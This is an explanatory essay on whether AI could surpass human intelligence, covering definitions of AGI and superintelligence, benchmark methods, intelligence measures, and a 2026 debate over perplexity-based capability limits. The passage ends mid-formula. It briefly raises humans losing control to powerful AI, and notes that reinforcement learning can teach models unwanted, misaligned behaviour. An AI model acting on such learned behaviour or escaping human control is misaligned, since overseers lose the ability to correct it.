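# Could AI outpace human intelligence, and what would it mean for humans to come second?

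## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) means computer systems that do work people otherwise do with their minds, such as answering questions, translating, proving theorems and writing software. Over a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). As the systems have improved, more people have asked whether AI could surpass humans at most or all mental work, how soon that might happen, and what coming second would mean for people.

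The economics writer Noah Smith (2026), in *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth*, writes that humans have been the most intelligent thing on the planet for all of recorded history and far longer, but will lose that position within a couple of years and arguably already have. He points out that AI can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, solve open problems in mathematics, and earn top marks in graduate courses. Most people can do none of these. He grants that nobody has an unarguable measure of intelligence and that AI does not think the way people do, but he doubts that this matters, since a submarine has no fins to paddle and still goes faster than any fish. He worries about how powerful AI will be. He expects living with it to be more like having a tiger in the house than like having his pet rabbit, which had just bitten him without doing any harm.

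Others accept that AI can rank above humans in intelligence but think this matters much less. In September 2026 the investor Clifford Sosin wrote that superintelligence had arrived and that most people had probably missed it because it turned out to be incremental. He invited readers to talk for an hour with Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, then with their ten smartest friends, and judge which was smarter. He expected the model to win. Yet he saw no sudden explosion of machine intelligence, only a very useful tool that would reshape the economy.

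Some scholars reject the idea of a contest between AI and human intelligence. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) that any single scale from less to more intelligent is arbitrary. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger object in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026) that the usual comparison is between a machine and one person, although human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes another view, that AI is a cultural technology like writing, the printing press or the library. If that is right, it may make little sense to ask whether AI is smarter than people.

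### From Turing to the laboratories

The idea that machines might overtake people is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a machine has to pass for a human being in conversation. A few years later the founders of the field disagreed about its name. John McCarthy wanted "artificial intelligence", while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing". Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review suggests that McCarthy's label has encouraged people ever since to picture the machines as individual minds. In 1965 I. J. Good, a colleague of Turing, made the argument that later writers built on. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person at intellectual activities could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones,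 and human intelligence would fall far behind. Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005 popularised this prospect as the "technological singularity", and in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "superintelligence" as the title of a book and formally defined the word.

In the past ten years the idea has become a business goal. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, write in *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that human-level artificial general intelligence has gone from far-fetched speculation to a target that many of the largest AI organisations hope to reach within a decade. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that his company is now aiming beyond that target, at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word" (quoted in the blog post *Sam Altman says superintelligence is near*). Meta has a division for building superintelligence, according to Gizmodo's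 *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The same article reports that more than 100,000 people, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

### Language models, agents and benchmarks

Most of the systems in this argument have a large language model at their core. A language model is a neural network, a program made of layers of many simple units loosely inspired by brain cells. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight. Developers give the network an enormous quantity of text from web pages, books and video transcripts and have it predict what comes next, instead of writing rules for how it should answer.

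Mitchell gives the example of a sentence that breaks off after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he". The network turns the words into lists of numbers, passes them through its layers and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. A separate program compares this prediction with the word that actually followed. It calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts the weights to make the right word more probable next time. "Deserved" should end up likely and "grapes" very unlikely. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights, and later models probably have more. This first stage, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts.

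Pre-training produces a model that is good at generating humanlike text but needs further training to hold a conversation or follow instructions. Developers show it examples of good answers. They also ask people to choose the best of several responses and reward the model for producing the kind people chose. In mathematics and programming, they can reward answers that pass a check for correctness.

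More recently they have trained models to write out intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before answering. The *International AI Safety Report* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model without this training answered "a sugar cube" and defended the answer. A reasoning model considered a pencil and a candle, checked them against the clues, and settled on a coffee bean. The extra steps use more computing power each time someone uses the model, so the quality of an answer depends partly on how much computation the user is willing to pay for.

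The United Nations panel defines an AI agent as a computer system that can plan and act on its own towards goals, using the tools it has. Developers build one by adding ordinary software, called scaffolding, that connects a model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer's controls. If a user asks an agent to fix a fault in a program, the model writes a first step, such as opening a file. The scaffolding carries out that step and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes the next step, and the process repeats until the fix works or the agent stops. The same model can therefore look weak when it answers a question once from memory but strong when it has tools and many attempts, so any comparison with a person depends on how the model is set up.

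Researchers make most such comparisons with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adds that a research community typically picks a benchmark as a shared way of comparing models, and that the test questions should be separate from the training data. One well-known benchmark, GSM8K, has more than eight thousand elementary-school math word problems. Another, FrontierMath, has hundreds of math problems ranging from undergraduate to research level.

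Test questions often leak onto the internet and from there into the training data. Mitchell reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. People who design exams for humans also assume that no candidate has memorised thousands of books, so a bar exam score may be much weaker evidence of a machine's ability than of a young lawyer's.

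### Human level, AGI, HLMI and superintelligence

"Human level" has a definite meaning only when the speaker names a group of people and a set of tasks. A pocket calculator is far above human level at arithmetic compared with any group of people. A chess program might beat every amateur and lose to the world champion. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, argues that such claims usually leave "human" unspecified, and that their apparent success depends on "quietly choosing a favorable reference class". People who make such claims can also widen or narrow the set of tasks after the fact.

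Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has the least settled definition of the terms used here. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed and can do essentially any job that would otherwise need human intelligence. More definitions have appeared since. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), by Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, collects seven, including OpenAI's and the one in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, comes from surveys that ask AI researchers when they expect it to arrive. The table lists these terms alongside two definitions of superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence or ASI.

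| Term and source | Whom the system must match or beat | At what |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (Genewein and colleagues) | The median person | Most cognitive tasks |
| AGI (*A Definition of AGI*) | A well-educated adult | The full breadth and depth of human cognition |
| AGI (OpenAI) | "Humans", with no group named | Most economically valuable work |
| HLMI (surveys of researchers) | Human workers, on quality and on cost, with no human help | Every task |
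| Superintelligence (Bostrom) | Humans, by a wide margin | Virtually all domains of interest |
| ASI (Genewein and colleagues) | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |

A system could cross one of these thresholds long before another. A machine that matched the median adult at most desk work would count as AGI under Genewein and colleagues' definition, but it would fall short of HLMI if it could not lay bricks or if running it cost more than paying a clerk. The surveys also cover full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could take over every occupation, whether or not employers have automated it.

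HLMI need not be superintelligence. A machine that beat every worker at every task by a little would still fall far short of the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. In their thought experiment, tens of thousands of perfectly coordinated experts spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform them in perhaps a tenth of the time. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because people with unlimited tools could always win by building an ASI first and giving it the problem. Their definition also excludes programs such as AlphaGo, which surpassed people at the board game Go but could do little else.

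Goldfeder and colleagues point to another difference between definitions, which the table does not show. Some definitions are based on what a system can do now, and others on how well it can learn something new. They favour the second kind, and would replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence, meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important people do and can also do tasks that people cannot do at all.

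Because "AGI" has so many meanings, informed people disagree about whether existing machines qualify. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises an argument that they do. People credit one another with general intelligence on the basis of behaviour and conversation alone, the argument goes, and current models meet that standard. *A Definition of AGI* gave the models of 2025 the kinds of cognitive test that psychologists give to people, and concluded that they were not AGI. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, doubts that AGI is well defined and prefers to speak of a continuum of increasingly powerful AI. His caution seems sensible, because AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Genewein and colleagues note that the first system to reach the human median on most tasks will already be superhuman on many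 of them.

At the end of 2026, the leading systems outperform nearly everyone on many well-defined intellectual tasks and have proved theorems that mathematicians had not proved. They still fail at some things most people find easy. Whether they amount to AGI depends on the definition, and no system meets the definition of HLMI or the standard that Genewein and colleagues set for ASI. Sosin writes that superintelligence has arrived, but he uses the word in a looser sense.

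### The questions inside the question

People who argue about whether AI will outpace human intelligence are often answering different questions. Saying that one kind of mind has passed another requires a way to rank them, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny that a single ranking exists. Even if minds can be ranked, perhaps only task by task, the comparison still needs a human reference point, which might be the median adult, a specialist, the best person alive or an entire research field. That choice can change the answer to whether AI has passed us.

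Passing that reference point in some domains does not show that machines can pass it in every domain. Smith expects the remaining human advantages to disappear because so much of the world's money and talent now goes into removing them. This extrapolation leaves open whether people are already near the upper limit of some abilities. It is also unclear how fast AI will advance. Genewein and colleagues consider both a plateau near human level and a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and they think progress may be better described as a series of large changes than as a single leap.

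The remaining questions are about people. One is whether they would lose control over what happens in the world, which is different from coming second at mathematics. Smith's tiger concerns this loss of control, which does not follow from any of the definitions in the table because they all measure performance rather than power. Another question is about purpose. Cowen, speaking to an audience at Google DeepMind in July 2026, asked what the sources of meaning in people's lives will be once very powerful AI exists. It is unclear how much the answer depends on rank, since almost everyone already knows of people who are better than they are at the things they care about.

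## Can intelligence be ranked on a single scale?

Suppose a person and an AI model take tests of three abilities, each marked out of 100. The person scores 60 on all three, and the model scores 95, 90 and 30. If each ability counts equally, the model averages 71.7 and the person 60. If the last ability matters far more than the others, with weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the person still averages 60 but the model drops to 42.5. Changing the weights reverses their ranking, even though their abilities are the same.

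Someone who says that AI is now more intelligent than people, without adding "at mathematics" or "at most office work", is usually assuming a complete ranking, in which, for any two minds, either one ranks higher or they tie. When there are several abilities, a complete ranking needs a rule for combining them into one number, and a justification for that rule. The justification doesn't always have to settle the exact weights. In the example, if the other two abilities have equal weight, the model leads as long as the last one has less than 52% of the total. People who disagree about the exact weights might still all put it below that.

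Dominance is a way to compare minds without weights. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good at everything on the list and better at something. A model that scored 95, 90 and 61 would dominate the person and come out ahead whatever weights anyone chose. But dominance leaves many pairs of minds unranked. In the original example, neither the model nor the person dominates the other, so anyone who wants to rank them still has to choose weights and justify them.

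### The general factor in human test scores

The best-known justification for a single scale comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects seemed to have little in common. Later psychologists found the same pattern in nearly every set of mental tests given to large groups. Spearman explained it by a general factor, now usually written *g*. Roughly, *g* is the weighted combination of test scores that best captures what the tests have in common, with more weight given to tests that correlate strongly with all the others. In a typical set of tests, *g* accounts for a little under half of the differences between people's scores. An IQ score estimates where a person stands on *g*.

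This is a good defence of a single scale for comparing people. When scores on vocabulary, arithmetic and mental rotation of shapes tend to rise together, most reasonable weightings rank people in roughly the same order, so the choice of weighting matters much less than in the example above.

However, *g* describes how people differ from one another. Tall adults tend to have long arms and big feet, so a single number for body size works fairly well for comparing adults, but it would work badly for comparing an adult with a flamingo. Similarly, a child who multiplies quickly is probably a good reader too, but a pocket calculator multiplies quickly and can't read.

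Psychologists also disagree about what produces the pattern in people. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that positive correlations could appear without any single underlying ability. Each test might draw on many small, independent abilities, and two tests would correlate because they shared some of them. If Thomson was right, *g* depends on how human abilities overlap, and a machine's might overlap differently. Even if Spearman was right, his finding was about human brains and upbringings, and might not apply to machines. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, complains that journalists keep giving AI systems IQ tests and college entrance exams while ignoring these differences.

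AI models might still have a general factor of their own. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) examined whether models that do well on supposed tests of general intelligence also do well elsewhere. They compared scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles, with rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. A model with a higher ARC-AGI score was often no better on LMArena. This is limited evidence, because voters also reward answers for being friendly or nicely laid out. But it suggests that a benchmark described as a test of intelligence may be a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

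Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality instead of looking for a hidden quantity called intelligence. They define generality as a model's expected performance over a range of tasks. Their formula includes a term, Q, that weights each task by how likely it is to come up. This makes the weighting explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights. They also warn that two systems might have the same average even though one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest ones, a difference that would matter to a user. So they propose looking at how success falls off as tasks get harder, as well as at the average.

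### An average over every computable task

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried in 2007 to avoid choosing the tasks by including all of them. They defined the intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action based on what has happened so far. An environment, μ, takes in the agent's action and returns an observation and a reward, so it contains both a task and a way of scoring it. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and whose total reward stays between 0 and 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Υ (upsilon) is the agent's final score.

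The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight, which halves with each extra bit of program length, so noughts and crosses should count for more than chess, and chess for much more than running a hospital. The weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, and keeps the infinite sum finite.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, use the score to support the idea that machine intelligence lies on a continuum from AGI to superintelligence and beyond. They place a theoretical agent called AIXI at the far end. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits what it has seen so far, treats simpler ones as more probable, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No agent can have a higher Legg-Hutter score. No computer can run AIXI or calculate the score exactly, and Genewein and colleagues stress that they do not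 use the score literally. They also point out that AIXI does not earn the highest reward in every environment. It has the highest weighted average, so which agent ranks first depends on the weights.

Those weights are less objective than they look, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The formula measures length on a reference machine, which is a particular universal computer. In a toy case with only two environments, A and B, the shortest program on one reference machine might be 10 bits long for A and 12 bits for B, so A counts four times as much. On another machine, A might take 13 bits and B 10, so B counts eight times as much. An agent that earns 0.9 in A and 0.2 in B would then score higher on the first machine than a rival that earns 0.4 in A and 0.8 in B, but lower on the second.

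The usual answer is that the choice of machine makes only a limited difference. Any universal computer can simulate any other with an interpreter, a program of fixed size that translates between them, so program lengths on the two machines can differ by no more than a constant. A few hundred bits hardly matter for a very long file, but they matter much more for these weights, because a difference of 100 bits can change a weight by a factor of 2^100, which is more than a million trillion trillion.

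In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter himself proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that, with a suitably chosen reference machine, any computable agent can score near the top of the scale. They concluded that the measure is subjective. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice. As one remedy, they suggest gathering as much data as possible from sources that people find interesting and training a general predictor on it. They also consider restricting the set of tasks to those "of current and future human interest", though a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Both ideas seem sensible to me as engineering, but with either one, people would again be choosing the weights.

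The same 2015 paper shows that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. Whenever two agents would act differently, someone could design an environment that rewards one agent's choice and gives the other nothing. An environment might reward only those who answer that two plus two is five, and a good mathematician would do badly there. Dominance is therefore possible only over a narrower list of tasks, such as the ones people care about. Choosing that list takes some judgement, but much less than assigning a weight to every task on it.

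### Stitching benchmarks together

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, starts from test results instead of theory. Its Epoch Capabilities Index puts AI models on one scale even if they have never taken the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one. But if models A and B have both taken one test, and B and C have both taken another, researchers can compare A and C through B.

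The statistical model behind the index is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)).

C_m is the capability of model m, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The slope, α_b, sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A computer starts with every capability and difficulty at zero, then adjusts all the numbers together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

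Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5, on its high setting, is at 2.65. The formula predicts scores of about 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, a small gap. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, it predicts 26% and 50%. Epoch rescales these numbers into the hundreds for the published index.

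The method assumes that one number can capture a model's capabilities, which Ho and colleagues write is "of course not the case". They made the assumption for simplicity and to see how well it would work. It works fairly well, with an average R² of 0.81 (1 would be a perfect fit) on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. So models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Some of this probably comes from mixing old and new models. A group of children aged five to fifteen would also show a very strong general factor, because the older ones are better at nearly everything.

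Some models did better or worse on particular tests than their index scores would predict. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the companies optimise for different things. Later in 2025 Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis, a method that finds the main directions in which scores vary. It found a large general component and a second one that Epoch nicknamed "Claudiness" because Claude models stood out on it. Models high in Claudiness were good at working as agents and weaker at vision and mathematics. Two models can therefore have the same index score but be good at different things.

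Equal gaps between scores on the index may not be equal gaps in ability. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ. Going from 85 to 100 adds 15 points, as does going from 115 to 130, but the increase in intelligence need not be the same, because the size of a point depends on the statistical model's assumptions. The ranking also depends on which benchmarks are included. If Epoch's collection has many tests of programming and mathematics and none of calming a frightened child, programming and mathematics will determine the order.

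The index has a more basic limitation for comparing AI with people, because all 179 test-takers were AI models. We can learn little about people from a general factor found among models, or about models from *g*. Researchers could give people the same benchmarks, but a single score would probably describe their abilities poorly, since people pass some tests that strong models fail and fail many that weak models pass.

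### Many dimensions and one winner

Some critics think it is a mistake to look for a single scale. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argued in a 2017 essay, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, that intelligence has no single dimension and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. He asks the reader to rank eight animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a squirrel. Nobody has a scientific way to do this. A squirrel can remember where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could, but it is less intelligent in other ways. Kelly compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, which placed fish below mammals and mammals below humans. Biologists now draw evolution as a branching tree, in which every living species has been evolving for equally long. Kelly expects AI to produce many new kinds of mind that will be alien to us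 but not superior.

The cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths made a related point in the Guardian in May 2026, saying that intelligence is not like height, which anyone can measure with a tape and get the same answer. He had argued in 2020, in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, that much of the character of human minds comes from short lives, limited brainpower and slow communication. Computers have different limits. They can learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they can copy what they have learned exactly. It would be surprising if minds that developed under such different conditions had the same strengths.

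Kelly and Griffiths make a good case that not every pair of minds can be ranked, but one mind could still be better than another on every dimension. A grown man is bigger than a newborn baby in height, weight, arm length and shoe size, so we can call him bigger without deciding how much each measurement matters. Similarly, if an AI system were better than every person at every task people care about, it would make sense to call it smarter than humans, even if there were no correct way to weight the dimensions of intelligence.

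Kelly's argument against dominance itself is that engineers cannot optimise everything at once, so a mind that does everything will lose to specialists at each particular thing. He points out that after two centuries of industry, machines as a group can outdo a person at any physical feat, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. That comparison is a reason for caution, but the trade-off is less of an obstacle than he suggests, because it applies to designs with the same resources. A modern laptop involves plenty of compromises and still beats a desktop computer from 1985 on speed, memory, storage and weight. Human brains have to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal, so there is no obvious reason why a much larger machine could not beat them at everything. A system can also send each task to a specialist program, and for most purposes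 it would not matter whether we called the result one mind or many.

Dominance is a very high bar, however. People do not dominate squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where they buried acorns, but hardly anyone would conclude that the two species are equally intelligent. One side can rank higher without full dominance when the exceptions are few and matter little. Deciding whether they matter little again requires a judgement about weights. That judgement is easy when comparing people with squirrels, but much harder with today's AI, which still fails at some things that most people find easy and that many jobs require.

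### A limit on intelligence, measured by perplexity

The choice of scale became a practical matter in late 2026. On 30 November OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on a series of thresholds and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Such a scheme needs a way to measure how capable a system is, and OpenAI favours perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ".

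Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text it has not seen before. It depends on the probability the model gave to each token, meaning a word or part of a word, that actually came next. If the probabilities for the right tokens are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N).

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives the right ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, so on average its uncertainty equals that of a choice between four equally likely options. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better for both.

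Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He writes that most techniques in modern AI harness intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a program to compress a huge amount of data. Compressing data is equivalent to predicting it, because a file takes less space if the program can guess most of what comes next. Genewein and colleagues offer some theoretical support, describing the training of a large predictor on internet-scale data as a limited approximation of the universal prediction that AIXI performs. Chen compares six definitions of intelligence and also finds the ability to predict the most promising, but adds that an intelligent agent must be able to benefit from its predictions.

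That addition is close to Anthropic's main objection. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures and a reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. But he says it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers and successful work. Kaplan argues that a limit on loss would give companies an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, even though that stage can teach models unwanted behaviour. They could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

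Loss alone can miss large differences in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026) gives the loss figures in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* and adds two more models. The table sets these figures beside the earlier estimates by Ho and colleagues.

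| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index | Estimate by Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902 to 0.904 | 127 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 2.09 |
| o1 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 142.5 | 2.28 (high setting) |
| o3 | 0.902 to 0.904 | 149 | 2.51 (high setting) |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models, but o1 and o3 score higher on both indices. A regulator who relied on loss alone could have held back GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

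Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much this matters over time, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch index still rose about half as fast as for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, which Ivanov is not sure of, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect, and by Kaplan's account, Pachocki's proposal called for common limits based on "loss and other measurements", not just loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly calls perplexity a good candidate for one such metric.

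The choice of text could also affect the result. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) notes that OpenAI measured its models on a fixed set of data from its own codebase. A model that was unusually good at OpenAI's style of programming would do better on that data than on poetry or case law. Ivanov's estimate hardly changed between code, web pages and a mixture of other text, which is somewhat reassuring, but companies would still need to agree on a shared test before they could compare their figures.

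Perplexity is also hard to use as a limit on how far AI may exceed people, because language models surpassed people on it years before anyone would have called the models more intelligent. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were consistently worse at predicting the next token than even the smallest version of GPT-3, which could barely hold a conversation. Perplexity can help show whether one language model is ahead of another, but the gap between a model's perplexity and a person's is a poor guide to which is more capable. OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, and it would need a measure other than perplexity to set a human baseline.

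## What "human level" means and where AI stands against it

Benchmarks usually describe their questions in detail but often give human performance as a single number labelled "human". That number might come from a few graduate students, some paid volunteers or thousands of schoolchildren, and using a different group could change whether the same AI system counts as human level.

### Fifty physics problems

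For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems from experts in many areas of theoretical physics. They asked for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not yet published. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to need a new answer. One problem concerns the Page time, roughly when a black hole's radiation starts to carry information out. An earlier paper had worked out a similar case in five dimensions. The solver has to find that paper, adapt its equations to four dimensions and write a program to solve them. This took one of that paper's own authors about a day. Before AI agents existed, other experts would have needed several days, and few had the right background to try.

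The best AI agent, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 problems right when it could search the web and run its own programs, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without the web it got 46. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 with or without the web, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose weights anyone can download, got 27 with it and 25 without.

Whether GPT-6 Astra is above human level on this test depends on the humans:

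- **The median adult** could not start on any of the problems, so the agent is far ahead.
- **A professional physicist** would struggle outside their own specialty. Chandra and colleagues doubt that anyone could attempt more than a fraction of the 50, so the agent is ahead here too.
- **The best specialist on each problem** can usually solve it in about a day or less. The agent is roughly level on accuracy and much cheaper.
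- **The group of about thirty contributors** had a solution to every problem, so the agent is roughly level with them. A few of their solutions contained subtle errors, which came to light only because GPT-6 Astra disagreed with them and turned out to be right.
- **A specialist using an AI agent** can now solve the Page time problem quickly and accurately, according to Chandra and colleagues. The agent alone has no clear lead over that pair.

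The comparison is less direct than these verdicts suggest, because no group of people took the test and experts only estimated the human times. Each agent took the full set only once under each condition, so another run could change a score by a few problems. Some contributors had also used AI to help work out their solutions. But Chandra and colleagues asked experts for the hardest problems they could think of and kept the ones that AI could solve, so the set was not chosen to make AI look better or worse.

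They also marked only the final answers. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric to mark each step of its physics problems, and the five models it tested did much worse. The models completed 49% to 68% of the problems that asked them to derive published results. On problems that changed the theoretical conditions and asked what followed, they completed 19% to 74% without tools. Some models completed more of these with tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out arguments. PHYRD's problems also differ from the earlier ones, so the gap may have several causes, but a correct final answer is probably weaker evidence of understanding than it looks.

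A physicist's job also includes much that neither test measures. Chandra and colleagues point out that before there is anything to solve, someone has to construct a theory, ask a worthwhile question about it and turn that question into a calculation. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard, and when asked to suggest problems, the agents fixate on details that people find dull. The researchers say they cannot quantify these impressions, which come from use and conversation.

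### A baseline of ordinary adults

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* starts from the abilities of ordinary adults rather than those of a profession. It divides human cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic ones.

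Testers would give an AI system many tasks for each faculty, preferably private ones that cannot be in its training data. They would give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school and otherwise match the population. For each faculty, they would work out what percentage of the sample the system beats. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

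According to the paper, a system below the human median on any faculty probably cannot do some jobs that most people can. A system above the median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, although even a good sample may miss the most able people alive.

These standards are more demanding than they sound. Suppose a system is at the 90th percentile on every faculty. One person in ten does that well on any given faculty. If the ten faculties were independent of one another, the share of people who did that well on all of them would be

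0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 (ten times) = 0.1¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion.

People's scores on different mental tests tend to rise together, so the share of people who reach the 90th percentile on all ten faculties lies between two extremes. If the faculties were independent, it would be one in 10 billion, so we would expect fewer than one such person among the 8 billion alive. If they were perfectly correlated, the same tenth of people would be at the top of all ten. Suppose that half the variation in each score comes from something common to all ten faculties and half is particular to that one, so that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 600 would reach the 90th percentile on everything.

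The same calculation complicates the middle profile. The paper treats a system that beats the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but the half it matches can differ from one faculty to the next. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all ten. With correlations of 0.5, one in eleven would be, and the other ten would fail this test of human generality. An AI system that fails because of one weak faculty could still be more useful than most of the people who fail, although its weakness might be far more severe than theirs.

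Nobody can yet say where today's models fall, because the three profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Good tests exist for some faculties, such as problem solving and parts of perception, but the paper finds large gaps in the tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Access to tools also makes results harder to interpret. If a model looks up a historical date online, its answer is evidence of search ability rather than memory. The paper suggests giving people the same tools as the machines, which seems fair except when one of the tools is another AI system.

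### A scale for the whole world

Adults who finished secondary school know more than the average human being. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to compare AI with everyone. They place each task at a level that depends on how many people in the world could do it:

L = −log_B(p).

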